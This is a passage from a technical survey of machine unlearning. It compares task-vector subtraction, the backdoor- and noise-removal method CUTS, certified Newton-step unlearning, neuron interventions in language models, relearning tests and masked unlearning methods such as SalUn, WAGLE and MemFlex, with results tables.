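The sum runs over 32 training examples of the task, and each term estimates how much the loss on one example would change if the weight were set to zero. Within each layer, the mask keeps the changes to the highest-scoring weights, about the top 30% at the researchers' usual setting. The edit then subtracts γ ⊙ τ with no scaling factor.

The score multiplies the gradient by the weight θ_i, which estimates the effect of setting that weight to zero. Subtraction instead reverses the change that fine-tuning made to the weight, which is usually far smaller than the weight itself. A weight can be essential to the task even if its change during fine-tuning contributed nothing. Multiplying the gradient by the change τ_i would estimate the effect of undoing that change.

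Tian and colleagues tested the method on six image tasks by subtracting vectors from a medium-sized pretrained CLIP model. On average, subtracting the whole vector lowered target accuracy from 51.4% to 8.2% and ImageNet accuracy from 68.3% to 58.3%. Subtracting the masked vector lowered target accuracy by the same amount, but ImageNet accuracy fell only to 61.9%, so the mask prevented about a third of the ImageNet drop.

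That figure probably overstates the mask's benefit. The two largest gains on the control task, about 7 points each, came when removing the skills of recognizing house numbers and classifying satellite images. Both tasks have ten classes, so guessing gives about 10%, and subtracting the whole vector pushed accuracy below that. A weaker subtraction without a mask might have suppressed these skills just as well and done less damage. On the three tasks with many more classes, where accuracy was still above guessing, the mask improved control accuracy by only 1 to 3 points. The comparison also lacks a random mask of the same size, so it can't show that the gains came from the choice of weights.

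### Ten skills in one robot policy

These image experiments start from a pretrained model and measure side effects on only one control task, so they don't show how removing one skill from a model with several affects each of the others. *Suppression Sticks, Locality Is Fragile* (Wang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) measures this for robot policies, which are models that turn camera images and a written instruction into movements.

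Their main model, MergeVLA, has about 1.4 billion weights and had learned the ten tasks of LIBERO-Goal, a simulated kitchen benchmark. They also trained an expert for each task from a shared starting checkpoint. They subtracted one expert's task vector at a time from the ten-task model and tested each edited model 20 times on every task. They ran each attempt from start to finish because a small early error changes what the camera sees afterwards.

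The next table shows the results at α = 1. Retention is the edited model's success rate on a control task divided by the unedited model's rate, averaged over the nine non-target tasks.

| Skill subtracted | Success before | Success after | Retention of the other nine |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Open the middle drawer | 95% | 0% | 44% |
| Put the wine bottle on the cabinet | 100% | 0% | 64% |
| Open the top drawer and put the bowl inside | 95% | 5% | 51% |
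| Push the plate to the front of the stove | 100% | 0% | 65% |
| Put the cream cheese in the bowl | 100% | 15% | 64% |
| Put the bowl on the stove | 100% | 100% | 44% |
| Put the bowl on the cabinet | 100% | 30% | 10% |
| Turn on the stove | 100% | 100% | 37% |
| Put the bowl on the plate | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Put the wine bottle on the rack | 95% | 0% | 0% |

Wang, Guo and colleagues count a skill as suppressed if its success rate is at most 20%, and the edit as selective if average success on the other tasks is at least 40%. By these rules, the edit selectively suppressed five skills, failed to suppress three and destroyed the whole policy in two cases. The cut-offs are lenient, because a robot that averages 40% on the other tasks has lost more than half of its other abilities. If the requirement were 45%, the edit for the middle drawer would no longer count as selective.

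Subtracting the vector for putting the bowl on the stove, one of the three resistant skills, left that skill perfect but more than halved success on the others. The (0.5, 0.5) expert did the same in the example with two weights. This is also a reason to leave such rows out when averaging side effects, since there is no successful removal to weigh against the damage.

### Choosing the strength of the edit

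For the five suppressible skills, Wang, Guo and colleagues then looked for the smallest α that reduced the target's success to zero. They retested these edits from 20 new starting positions to avoid judging them on the same attempts used to choose α.

| Skill subtracted | α | Target success | Average retention | Worst control |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Open the middle drawer | 0.75 | 0% | 78% | 35% |
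| Wine bottle on the cabinet | 1.0 | 0% | 65% | 0% |
| Top drawer and bowl | 1.0 | 0% | 48% | 0% |
| Push the plate | 1.0 | 0% | 65% | 0% |
| Cream cheese in the bowl | 1.25 | 0% | 4% | 0% |

All five target skills stayed at 0% success, although 20 failures in a row are compatible with a true success rate of up to 16%. Average retention was 52%. Four of the five edits completely disabled at least one other skill, and the fifth lowered one to 35%.

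The cream cheese result shows how narrow the useful range of α can be. At α = 1, the target still succeeded 15% of the time and the other skills kept 64% of their success. Raising α to 1.25 eliminated the target's remaining success and nearly all of the other skills' success. At 1.5, subtracting any of the eight vectors that hadn't already destroyed the policy reduced its target to zero, including the three resistant ones, but it also caused widespread damage to other skills. For the middle drawer, a weaker edit raised retention from 44% to 78%. Finding these values required running the robot on both the target and the other tasks.

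### Direction, size and the luck of the expert

A large enough change in any direction will break a network, so failure on the target task isn't enough to show that the edit removed that skill specifically. Wang, Guo and colleagues tested a random change of the same size as the drawer vector. Success at opening the middle drawer fell only from 100% to 75%, compared with 0% after subtraction. Adding the drawer vector instead of subtracting it reduced success to 50%. So the direction of the edit matters a good deal, but its size also does harm. The random change also reduced success on the top-drawer task from 95% to 40%, a much larger side effect than random vectors had in CLIP.

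How the expert was trained made almost as much difference as the direction. Wang, Guo and colleagues trained the drawer expert three times, varying only the order of the data. At α = 1, subtraction left drawer success at 0%, 70% and 5%. They also varied the rank of LoRA's add-on matrices, which limits how complicated the changes can be. Success after subtraction was 0% with rank 64, 5% with rank 32 and 95% with rank 16, even though the rank-16 expert's stored changes were the largest of the three. The main results in the table come from one training run per expert, so the ten skills might well sort differently in another run.

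### Restricting the edit to part of the network

Wang, Guo and colleagues divided the 24 layers of the language model inside the policy into early, middle and late bands, and subtracted the weight changes in one band at a time. For the three skills they tested, success stayed between 80% and 100% whichever band they edited, but fell to zero when they subtracted the changes at all depths. This suggests that none of these skills was confined to a single band.

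This doesn't prove that the skills are spread over all the layers, because editing one band is also a smaller edit. If the changes are spread evenly, a third of the layers carries about 58% of the vector's length. As a rough comparison, subtracting the whole drawer vector at half strength reduced success to 55%, while subtracting single bands left it at 90% or more. For this skill, the edit's spread across layers probably matters as well as its size. For the other two skills, half-strength edits had about as little effect as single-band edits, so size alone could explain the result.

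Dividing the policy by component worked better. The vision and language part accounts for most of the change in weights. Subtracting the drawer changes only from that part still reduced drawer success to 0%, and average success on three control tasks was 70%, compared with 38% when the edit also covered the parts that handle movement and the robot's sense of its own position. Editing only the part that generates movements left drawer success at 80%. Choosing the vision and language part required no data, but it contains more than a billion weights, so this edit does not localise the skill to a few thousand weights.

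### Removing several skills

An owner may later want to remove a second skill, but in these experiments the method could not remove two skills without badly damaging the others. When Wang, Guo and colleagues subtracted the vectors for the middle drawer and the wine bottle together, they reduced the strength to 0.71 to keep the total change about as large as for one skill. Success on both target skills fell to 0%, but success on the control skills also fell, to 10%. With three or more vectors, success on every skill was 0%. Subtracting the two vectors one after the other at full strength also destroyed the policy.

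They tried to prevent this by making the two vectors perpendicular to each other, or to the vectors of the skills to be kept. At full strength the policy still collapsed. At half strength the robot kept the control skill but still succeeded at the targets 15% to 40% of the time. The adjustment could change the vectors only slightly, since the ten task vectors were already nearly perpendicular, with an average cosine of 0.011 (zero means exactly perpendicular). Perpendicular task vectors had not prevented interference in the merging experiments either.

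Someone who has the experts could instead remove a skill by starting from the base model and adding the vectors of only the skills worth keeping, but this failed here too. Adding one expert's vector gave the base model that expert's skill, with a success rate of 95%, but adding the average of two vectors produced a policy that could do neither task. Two merging methods, including DARE, did no better.

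### Where selective subtraction fails

The ten kitchen tasks are fairly different from one another. LIBERO also has sets whose tasks share more movements. In one, every task is to put an object into a basket, and in another, the tasks are long sequences with common steps. Wang, Guo and colleagues repeated the experiment on these sets and on two larger policies, OpenVLA-7B and π0.5.

| Policy | Tasks | Selective edits | Average success on controls |
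| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MergeVLA | Varied goals | 5 of 10 | 37.7% |
| MergeVLA | Spatial arrangements | 0 of 4 | 61.7% |
| MergeVLA | Objects into a basket | 0 of 4 | 5.8% |
| MergeVLA | Long sequences | 0 of 4 | 11.7% |
| OpenVLA-7B | Varied goals | 3 of 3 | 50.8% |
| π0.5 | Varied goals | 3 of 4 | 54.6% |
| π0.5 | Long sequences | 0 of 4 | 3.3% |

The 61.7% for spatial tasks looks good only because most of those edits failed to suppress their targets. The one that succeeded also suppressed every other skill. Otherwise, all three policies show the same pattern, although they produce movements in quite different ways. Subtraction can be selective for varied tasks but is destructive for tasks with shared parts. Shared movements are a natural explanation, but Wang, Guo and colleagues treat this as a hypothesis because they didn't measure the overlap in behaviour separately.

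The weights alone did not predict which edits would be destructive. The average cosine between task vectors was almost the same in all four sets of tasks. Within the varied goals, the cosine between two skills' vectors barely correlated with how much removing one skill damaged the other. The loss on recorded demonstrations was also misleading. Adding two task vectors to the ten-skill model raised this loss less than subtracting one did, yet the addition ruined the policy, while the subtraction was selective.

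A diagnostic that uses examples did somewhat better. It makes a small subtraction and measures the ratio of how far the model's hidden features move on the target task to how far they move on the other tasks. Among the ten kitchen skills, a higher ratio generally meant that the target was easier to suppress. But the ratio didn't predict what would happen to the other skills, and in the spatial set, the only skill that subtraction could suppress had the lowest ratio.

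### Relearning the drawer

Wang, Guo and colleagues also checked whether the edit had erased a skill or only suppressed it. After subtracting the drawer vector, they fine-tuned the edited model on the drawer task, along with a base model that had never been trained on that task. After 250 training steps, the edited model succeeded in 17 of 20 attempts (85%) and the base model in none. After 500 steps, the edited model succeeded 95% of the time and the base model 100%.

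The researchers read the head start as consistent with suppression, which is probably right, but the comparison is weaker than it could be. The base model appears to be the checkpoint from which they trained the experts, in which case it had not learned the other nine tasks either. The edited model may have recovered quickly partly because it could still move the robot around that kitchen. A fairer baseline would be a model trained on the other nine tasks but not the drawer. The researchers had trained one for another comparison but didn't include it in this test.

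Some further evidence suggests that much of the skill was still there. On images from the drawer task, the edited model's hidden features remained similar to the original's at every layer, with an average score of 0.89, where 1 means identical up to rotation and scaling. The researchers didn't record what two unrelated sets of features would score, so this figure is hard to judge. Anyone who has the drawer expert can also restore the skill without training by adding the vector back.

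### The data behind a data-free edit

The subtraction itself uses no data and takes less than a second on an ordinary processor. On the middle-drawer task, Wang, Guo and colleagues compared it with methods that use data, testing them all from the same starting positions. Every method reduced the success rate on the target task to 0%.

Gradient ascent on the drawer examples alone destroyed every other skill. Of two methods that also train on examples of the skills to be kept, one left average control success at 66.1%, below subtraction's 73.9%, and the other left it at 88.3%. Retraining without the drawer task gave 95.6%, about the same as the unedited model. Subtraction therefore did fairly well for an edit made without data, but the drawer was its best case among the five skills that could be suppressed.

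Training the expert, which happens earlier, requires data. In this experiment, each expert trained for 10,000 steps on demonstrations of one skill, which took 6 to 18 hours on a powerful graphics processor. The expert must also start from the right checkpoint. Wang, Guo and colleagues report that subtracting a ready-made vector for several tasks at once caused broad damage, so a public checkpoint with a mixture of skills can't replace an expert trained on one skill. Choosing α requires further trials of the target skill and the other skills.

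A company that expects removal requests could train one expert for each skill while it still has the data, and keep the experts after deleting the data. This takes a lot of storage, because a full task vector is as large as the model and the company has to keep all of them if it doesn't know which skill it will need to remove. Zeng and colleagues reduce the storage needed by keeping a smaller number of mixed vectors, from which they reconstruct an approximation of each original. The error in the edit then depends on how good the reconstruction is. This is a concern because raising α by a quarter can turn a selective edit into a destructive one.

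There is usually no such collection of experts for a model that someone else trained. The weights alone are then not enough for subtraction, and the user has to make the missing vector from examples of the skill.

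## Removing a skill with substitute data

A user without the training data or a ready-made expert can sometimes make examples of the unwanted skill. Suppose a company finds a backdoor in an image model. An attacker added a white patch to some training images and labelled them "airplane", so the model calls any picture with the patch an airplane. The company doesn't have the poisoned images, but it can paste the same patch onto other pictures.

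In *Subtract the Corruption*, Mozafari, Wani and colleagues (2025) use such pictures to build a vector to subtract. Their method, CUTS, targets backdoors and wrong labels in the training data. A backdoor resembles a skill because the model has learned to detect a pattern and respond to it. Random wrong labels are less like a skill because they follow no pattern, so a network can fit them only by memorising individual images.

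### Strengthening the fault to find its direction

CUTS first makes the fault worse. It fine-tunes the faulty model on substitute examples that all contain the fault, which turns θ_faulty into θ_sub. If the examples have random labels, for instance, the model ends up guessing almost at random. CUTS then takes the difference in weights and subtracts a multiple of it from the faulty model:

τ_sub = θ_sub − θ_faulty

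θ_edit = θ_faulty − ατ_sub

This vector starts from the faulty model, whereas an expert's task vector starts from an earlier checkpoint. CUTS is therefore an option for users of repackaged models, who may have only the final weights.

Mozafari and colleagues reason that training on partly faulty data teaches a model both the intended task and the fault, and that the total weight change is roughly the sum of the changes for each. Subtracting the fault's share should then leave approximately the model that clean data would have produced. Their measurements fit this picture only loosely, because τ_sub was almost perpendicular to the total change from the original training. The edit therefore mostly moves the weights in a new direction instead of reversing part of that change.

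CUTS also uses no mask. It changes all the weights except a fixed output layer in CLIP and the normalisation layers in some other networks. Its success is therefore evidence that unlearning can work without the original data, but not that a fault or skill sits in a small region.

### Choosing the multiple without clean data

The earlier robot experiments showed that results depend heavily on α and that finding a good value can take many trials. CUTS tries 80 values between 0.05 and 4 and compares them using only the substitute examples.

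For a backdoor, the method measures the attack success rate, which is the share of pictures with the trigger that the model assigns to the attacker's chosen class. It then takes the smallest α that brings this rate to 1% or less. The user has to know the trigger, so the method can't remove a backdoor that nobody has found.

There is no trigger to test when the problem is wrong labels, and the substitute pictures come without correct labels, so CUTS relies on the observation that label noise makes the model's features for different classes overlap. For each picture, it finds the k pictures with the most similar features and calculates the share that the model puts in the same class as that picture. The average of these shares, SA(α), is high when the classes form tight, separate clusters.

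A model that put every picture in one class would get a perfect average, so the score includes a penalty:

score(α) = SA(α) − max(0, r − V(α)) / r

Here V(α) is the number of classes that the model assigns to at least k + 1 pictures, and r is the number of classes that should reach this level. With ten classes and r = 10, a model that assigns every picture to the same class has SA = 1 and V = 1, so its score is 1 − 9/10 = 0.1. CUTS chooses the α with the highest score.

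### Recovery from wrong labels

Mozafari and colleagues trained classifiers on standard image collections after changing 10% to 80% of the labels. For substitute data, they used images set aside from the same collections, equal in number to 2% of the training images, and gave them the same kind of wrong labels. In CLIP, CUTS restored an average of 69.4% of the lost accuracy. Subtracting a random vector of the same size had almost no effect.

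Networks without pretraining recovered only 34.7% in the main comparison, and 27.5% when averaged over all noise levels. But pretraining alone isn't enough. The next table compares four networks on CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten classes, with 40% of the labels randomly changed. The first three columns of figures show accuracy in per cent.

| Network | Faulty model | After CUTS | Trained without the wrong labels | Recovery |
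| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CLIP | 76.2 | 95.5 | 98.5 | 87% |
| DINOv3 | 81.3 | 95.4 | 98.8 | 81% |
| ViT pretrained on ImageNet | 72.7 | 81.6 | 93.7 | 42% |
| ResNet-18, not pretrained | 60.0 | 65.8 | 87.4 | 21% |

CLIP and DINOv3 had much broader pretraining than the ImageNet model. Mozafari and colleagues suggest that better pretraining makes the directions for the fault and the proper task more distinct. The table is consistent with this, but the networks also differ in other ways.

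A simple alternative, clean fine-tuning, trains the faulty model further on the same few pictures with correct labels. CUTS had a higher average recovery in CLIP, partly because recovery is a percentage of the accuracy lost, so a small change can strongly affect the average when little was lost. With 10% wrong labels in CIFAR-100 (a similar collection with 100 classes), CLIP had lost only 2.0 points of accuracy. Clean fine-tuning lowered accuracy by another 1.1 points, which counts as a recovery of −55%. With 80% wrong labels, there was far more accuracy to regain, and clean fine-tuning reached 74.3%, compared with 64.9% for CUTS. CUTS has the advantage of not needing correct labels for the pictures.

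The substitute examples in these tests had exactly the right kind of fault, but a user would often have to guess what kind was needed. Mozafari and colleagues also tried Clothing1M, a set of clothing pictures with real labelling mistakes. They treated the mistakes as random and used 1,000 substitute pictures. Accuracy rose from 66.4% to 69.3%, compared with 71.6% after fine-tuning on correct labels.

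### Removing a backdoor

Mozafari and colleagues scored backdoor removal by multiplying a model's accuracy on ordinary pictures by the share of attacks that failed. A model with 90% accuracy on which 10% of attacks still worked would score 81. In CLIP, CUTS averaged 90.3, close to the 94.5 of models never trained on poisoned pictures. Potion, a specialised method for removing backdoors, averaged 54.5. Fine-tuning on clean pictures scored zero because nearly every attack still worked.

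Potion's low average comes largely from heavily poisoned training sets. When 2% of the CIFAR-10 pictures had the trigger, Potion kept accuracy at 98.4% and stopped nearly all attacks. When 10% or 20% had it, Potion reduced accuracy to about 10%, no better than guessing. In networks without pretraining, CUTS and Potion had similar averages (69.3 and 66.4), and Potion did less damage on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100.

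CUTS therefore works well on a backdoor, a fault much like a skill, at least in a strongly pretrained image model. It is less clear whether CUTS erases the backdoor. Plots of the edited model's features show pictures with the trigger moving back towards their true classes, so the edit changes the model's internal features as well as its final answer. But Mozafari and colleagues didn't test how quickly the backdoor would return if someone fine-tuned the edited model on a few poisoned pictures.

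### Estimating the curvature of unseen data

CUTS has no proof that its result is close to a retrained model. Ahmed and colleagues prove a bound on the difference, but their method needs the actual forget set rather than substitute data, and it applies only to linear classifiers or linear approximations of networks.

At the end of training, the gradient of the total loss is zero, so the gradients on the forget set and the remaining data cancel out: ∇_r = −∇_f. Once the forget set is gone, only the gradient on the remaining data is left, and the weights w* are no longer optimal. A single Newton step moves them to approximately the new optimum:

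w_new = w* + H_r⁻¹∇_f

H_r is the matrix of second derivatives of the loss on the remaining data, which describes how the loss curves around w*. The user can calculate ∇_f from the forget set but can't calculate H_r without the remaining data.

To estimate it, Ahmed and colleagues make many small random adjustments v to the weights. For each one, the loss on the remaining data changes by about

ΔL_r ≈ −∇_f · v + ½ vᵀH_r v

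If the user knew ΔL_r for enough adjustments, they could solve for H_r. Ahmed and colleagues use the change in loss on the forget set, ΔL_f, instead of ΔL_r and look for the matrix that best fits all the equations. They also add random noise to the final weights to hide remaining traces of the deleted data.

The guarantee requires that the loss is convex (bowl-shaped, with no separate valleys), that training reached the exact optimum, and that ΔL_r and ΔL_f always differ by at most ε. For a model with d weights, the error in the estimated matrix is then at most 2ε√d/(2 + d). This bound implies a limit on the gradient that remains on the retained data after the edit; for a retrained model, that gradient would be zero. The limit grows roughly with the square of the number of deleted examples.

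The condition on ε is stricter than it looks. Because the two gradients are equal and opposite, a small adjustment that lowers the loss on one set tends to raise it on the other. ΔL_r and ΔL_f can be close only if these gradients are small and the two losses have similar curvature. This is plausible when the forget set is a random sample of the training data, but much less so when it contains all the examples of one skill, which may differ greatly from the rest.

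The main experiments used random samples. On CIFAR-10, with a linear classifier on top of a fixed network, deleting 5% of the examples gave the same accuracy as retraining. Deleting 10% left the edited model 2 to 4 points less accurate than the retrained model on the various sets of pictures, and deleting 15% left it 14 to 15 points less accurate. With 10% deleted, the edited model's test accuracy was 70%, compared with 72% after retraining and at most 52.1% for four other methods that don't use the retained data.

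The retrained model also recognised 72% of the deleted pictures, the same percentage as for new pictures. Deleting a random sample removes the influence of particular pictures but leaves the skill of recognising such pictures almost unchanged, so these results provide little evidence about removing skills.

*A Certified Unlearning Approach without Access to Source Data* includes a test closer to skill removal. Its method also uses the forget set and a Newton step, but estimates the curvature from a surrogate dataset that resembles the original data. In one experiment, it removed an entire class from a CIFAR-10 model with a linear approximation. Accuracy fell to 5.1% on that class and was 93.5% on the retained data. Relearning the class took 132 training iterations, compared with 142 for a model retrained without it, which is good evidence of erasure in this simplified setting.

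The right amount of noise to add depends on the distance between the surrogate and original data distributions. The proof assumes that the user knows this distance, but in practice the user has to estimate it from the model and the surrogate data, which weakens the guarantee.

### Blocking a skill without changing any weights

One can intervene while the model is running instead of editing its weights. Li, Sun and Weng (2025) developed two such methods for language models in *Effective Skill Unlearning through Intervention and Abstention*. Both act on feed-forward neurons, the units whose values change with each input.

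Neuron Adjust needs examples of the skill to remove and of another skill to keep. Li and colleagues run the model on both sets and record each neuron's average value and standard deviation, (μ_f, σ_f) for the unwanted skill and (μ_r, σ_r) for the other. They select the neurons whose averages differ most, between 0.5% and 3% of them in the mathematics and coding tests. When a selected neuron has a value v that is more typical of the unwanted skill, the method usually replaces it with

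v_new = μ_r − σ_r (v − μ_f) / σ_f

Suppose a neuron averages 2 on mathematics, with a standard deviation of 1, and 0 on coding, with a standard deviation of 0.5. Removing mathematics changes a value of 3, which is one standard deviation above the mathematics average, to −0.5, which is one standard deviation below the coding average.

Key Space Detection needs only examples of the unwanted skill. It treats the values of all the neurons in a layer as a point in a space with one dimension per neuron, and draws a box around the points the examples produce. The box extends a chosen number of standard deviations from the average in every dimension. If a new query falls inside the box, the model stops and returns "Your query is not valid." In Llama-3-8B, a box of 15 to 20 standard deviations contained nearly all the mathematics queries and none of the coding queries.

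Both methods can work with substitute data. Li and colleagues used training questions from two public benchmarks, GSM8K (school mathematics) and MBPP (Python programming), and tested on other questions from the same benchmarks. With boxes for both skills in Llama-3-70B, the mathematics score fell from 47.5% to 8.1% and the coding score from 61.1% to 0.5%. The score on MMLU, a broad exam, fell only from 64.9% to 64.8%.

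The tiny drop on MMLU is a strength, but it also suggests that the model does not refuse all mathematics questions. MMLU includes several sets of them, and refusing them all should have lowered the score by more than 0.1 points. The box probably responds to questions that resemble GSM8K in form, so the model might still solve mathematics problems in other formats.

Neuron Adjust changes how the model processes a query, but it is less selective. When Li and colleagues used it to remove the ability to answer questions in German, Chinese, Vietnamese or Arabic, performance in one or more other languages also fell significantly. An older method that permanently disables neurons did even worse. When it was used to remove coding but keep mathematics, disabling just 0.01% of the neurons made the model produce nonsense, which suggests that the two skills share important neurons.

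Both new methods leave the weights unchanged, so they don't erase anything, and anyone who controls the model can switch the intervention off. This may be acceptable for a company that runs the model on its own servers, but the methods offer no protection once the weights are public.

### Reviving a removed class without its images

A method that changes the weights may still not erase the skill, so this needs to be checked. Dehghani and colleagues use a relearning test to check it for a class removed from an image classifier.

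The test works on the features that enter the classifier's final layer. Dehghani and colleagues generate random points in this feature space and use the model to assign each one to a class. They keep the most confidently classified points with their assigned labels. They also keep the least confidently classified points, which tend to lie near the boundaries between classes, and relabel them as the removed class. They then train only the final layer on both groups.

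Dehghani and colleagues prove that the random, relabelled points needn't look like a real class to bring it back. A training step on them makes the model favour the removed class over another class, on average over the removed class's real pictures, if the mean of the relabelled points lies in roughly the same direction as the mean of those pictures' features. The proof covers only one step and ignores the effect of the other group of points, so it explains how revival can happen but doesn't predict how far it will go.

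The table shows the average accuracy (%) of ResNet-18 models on the removed class after this treatment. Before the treatment, no average was above 9%. TinyImageNet is a dataset with 200 classes.

| Model | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | TinyImageNet |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Retrained without the class | 32.7 | 46.7 | 39.4 |
| Bad Teacher | 96.2 | 97.1 | 44.2 |
| DELETE | 95.2 | 61.4 | 33.8 |
| SalUn | 80.9 | 35.7 | 22.8 |
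| Negative Gradient+ | 23.1 | 69.3 | 30.6 |

On CIFAR-10, Bad Teacher, DELETE and SalUn left the class far easier to revive than in the retrained model, which is strong evidence that they suppressed it rather than erased it. But a method's result on one dataset doesn't carry over to another. Negative Gradient+ left the class harder to revive than in the retrained model on CIFAR-10 but much easier on CIFAR-100, while SalUn showed the opposite pattern.

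Dehghani and colleagues emphasise each method's worst class, which makes leftover knowledge look more common than the averages do. For example, classes removed with SalUn on CIFAR-100 were harder to revive on average than in the retrained model, but the worst class was slightly easier.

A failed revival doesn't prove erasure either. When DELETE removed five CIFAR-100 classes at once, the random points revived none of them. But a different procedure, which used five real pictures per class, brought accuracy on them back to 39.0%, compared with 8.2% in the retrained model. This shows that DELETE had left knowledge of those classes in the model.

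### What each method needs and guarantees

The methods for users without an expert differ in both the data they require and what anyone has proved about them.

| Method | Data needed | What it changes | Guarantee |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CUTS | Substitute examples of the fault | Nearly all weights | None |
| Neuron Adjust | Substitute examples of the unwanted skill and one to keep | Neuron values during use | None |
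| Key Space Detection | Substitute examples of the unwanted skill | The answer, which becomes a refusal | Queries outside the box are unaffected |
| Curvature estimated from the forget set | Forget set | Linear or linearised classifier | Bounded gradient on the retained data, if the loss is convex and both sets respond alike |
| Curvature estimated from surrogate data | Forget set and a surrogate dataset | Linear or linearised classifier | Close to retraining, if the loss is strongly convex and the distance between datasets is known |

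The two methods that guarantee closeness to retraining both need the original examples that are being deleted. Radić and colleagues proved that even those examples aren't enough in general. Curvature estimation avoids this limit by assuming that the retained data responds like the forget set, and the certified method avoids it by using other data. A model could also store more information about its training data from the start. In one simple case, supporting up to m deletions requires storing on the order of m times as much information as ordinary training does.

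A user with only substitute data therefore has to rely on tests, and the missing training data limits these too. The relearning test needs only the released model and some real pictures of the class to measure the result. But the comparison with a retrained model, which shows whether any knowledge was left over, requires the retained data.

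## Restricting unlearning and factual edits to selected weights

Removing one skill and sparing another can require weight values that resetting can't produce and that subtraction produces only with the right expert. Someone with examples of what should go can instead train the model to forget, and let the training find the new values. A mask then limits where the training may change the model:

θ ← θ − η(m ⊙ ∇L)

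Here L is a loss that falls as the model forgets, ∇L is its gradient, η is the learning rate and m is the mask. Each training step changes only the weights where m is one. A grafting mask, by contrast, is applied after fine-tuning to select from the changes already made.

In the two-weight example, a model (*a*, *b*) has skill 1 if *a* + *b* is at least 1 and skill 2 if *b* is at least 1, so the fine-tuned model (1, 1) has both. Unlearning skill 1 with the mask (1, 0) pushes *a* just below zero and leaves skill 2 intact. Using the mask (0, 1) instead lowers *b*, which immediately destroys skill 2. The choice of mask therefore determines whether skill 2 survives, and several unlearning methods assume that the choice matters in the same way in large networks.

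### How SalUn, WAGLE and MemFlex choose weights

*SalUn* (Fan, Liu and colleagues, 2023) scores each weight by the size of its gradient on the forget set, which shows how strongly a slight change in the weight would affect the loss there. It selects the half of the model's weights that score at or above the median. It then trains the selected weights on forget-set pictures with random wrong labels and correctly labelled pictures from the remaining data. For image generators, it trains the model to treat the unwanted prompt like a different one.

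One test compared models made to forget a random 10% of the CIFAR-10 training pictures with a model retrained without them. Averaged over four measures, SalUn differed from the retrained model by 1.15 points, and random relabelling without a mask differed by 7.15. Another test used a random mask in an image generator to check whether the choice of weights mattered. The generator sometimes produced noise for the forgotten class and worse pictures of other classes, although the evidence for this is a set of sample pictures.

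SalUn's score ignores what the model should keep. Jia, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *WAGLE*, include it by asking how the forget loss would respond if someone rescaled one weight slightly and the rest of the model then readjusted to do as well as possible on the retained data. After some approximations, the score of weight i is

S_i = θ_i g_i − h_i g_i / c

where g_i is the weight's gradient on the forget set and h_i its gradient on the retain set. The first product estimates the direct effect of rescaling the weight, and the second corrects for the readjustment. The constant c stands for the curvature of the retain loss, which the derivation assumes is the same for every weight.

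Jia and colleagues set c to a millionth in two tasks and to ten thousand or a million in the other two. Dividing the second term by a millionth probably makes it dominate the score, while dividing it by ten thousand nearly removes it, so WAGLE in practice uses two rather different scores. Jia and colleagues recommend a small c when the retained examples resemble the training data and a large c when they don't. A user without the original data may therefore end up with a large c and a mask that hardly depends on the retain set.

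WAGLE worked best when it selected between 80% and 95% of the weights, so it makes more sense to think of its mask as protecting the remaining 5% to 20% than as localising anything. That protection seems useful. Jia and colleagues applied two unlearning methods to Zephyr-7B, a language model with 7 billion weights, to remove hazardous knowledge of biology and computer security. The table shows accuracy in per cent on multiple-choice questions.

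| Method | Hazardous knowledge | General exam (MMLU) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Original model | 54.0 | 58.2 |
| Gradient difference, all weights | 34.4 | 44.6 |
| Gradient difference with WAGLE | 31.3 | 55.3 |
| Negative preference optimisation, all weights | 31.3 | 37.5 |
| Negative preference optimisation with WAGLE | 29.7 | 50.3 |

Gradient difference trains the model to do worse on the forget set and well on the retain set. Negative preference optimisation is a more stable variant that treats the forget set as examples of bad answers. With either method, the mask preserved far more general knowledge and removed slightly more hazardous knowledge. But the comparison has no random mask, so the gain could come from freezing some of the weights, regardless of which ones. The table also covers only the model's answers, which don't show whether the knowledge was erased or suppressed.

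MemFlex, the method of Tian, Liang and colleagues (2024), in *To Forget or Not?*, selects whole modules of a language model. Its purpose is to separate closely related facts, for instance to forget an author's address but remember the author's awards. The method replaces the answer to each question in the forget set with a random one, calculates the gradient, and averages over five such replacements. It does the same for the questions to retain. For each module, it then computes the cosine of the angle between the two gradients:

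cos = (G_f · G_r) / (‖G_f‖ ‖G_r‖)

MemFlex selects a module if the cosine between its forget and retain gradients is below one threshold and the size of its forget gradient is above another. Suppose a module has two weights, a forget gradient of (3, 1) and a retain gradient of (2, 1). The cosine is 0.99, so training the module to forget the address would also disturb the information about the awards, and MemFlex does not select it. If the retain gradient were (−1, 3), the cosine would be zero, and MemFlex would select the module as long as its forget gradient was large enough.

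Tian, Liang and colleagues report that MemFlex improved their success measure by about 8% on average over existing methods, on two language models with about 7 billion weights each. On private facts, which they had taught the models by fine-tuning, MemFlex achieved the best balance between forgetting and retention because it preserved what the models should keep, although it removed the rest only moderately well. *LACUNA* (2026) later tested MemFlex's choice of weights against a known location.

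| Method | What the mask selects | Data for the mask | Data for the training |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SalUn | Half of the individual weights | Forget set | Forget and retain sets |
| WAGLE | Usually 80% to 95% of the individual weights | Forget and retain sets | Forget and retain sets |
| MemFlex | Whole modules that pass two thresholds | Forget and retain sets | Forget and retain sets |

None of the three methods needs an earlier checkpoint, which helps when the knowledge comes from pretraining. All three need examples of what to forget and what to keep, but these need not come from the original training data. To remove hazardous knowledge from Zephyr, Jia and colleagues used texts from a public benchmark instead of the model's own training data.

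### Replacing SalUn's mask with a random one

In *Gradient Concentration, Not Weight Saliency, Explains Representation-Level Class Unlearning*, Habbati, Merlo and colleagues (2026) tested whether SalUn's choice of weights matters. They trained ResNet-18, a small image classifier, on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, then removed one class at a time by random relabelling. During removal, they allowed changes to only the half of the weights that SalUn selects, to a random half, or to all of them. They kept everything else the same, including the starting model, the loss and the learning rate. They ran this comparison for ten classes in each dataset, with three random seeds.

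All three versions had 0% accuracy on the removed class. Habbati and colleagues then measured how easily the class could be recovered from the model's internal features. For one measure, prototype recovery, they averaged the features of five pictures from the removed class and checked whether other pictures of that class were closer to this average than to the averages for the remaining classes. The table shows the percentage that were.

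| Model | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| SalUn's mask | 93.2 | 25.5 |
| Random mask of the same size | 93.9 | 26.7 |
| No mask | 93.6 | 27.4 |
| Retrained without the class | 41.5 | 25.5 |
| Untrained network | 25.5 | 22.4 |

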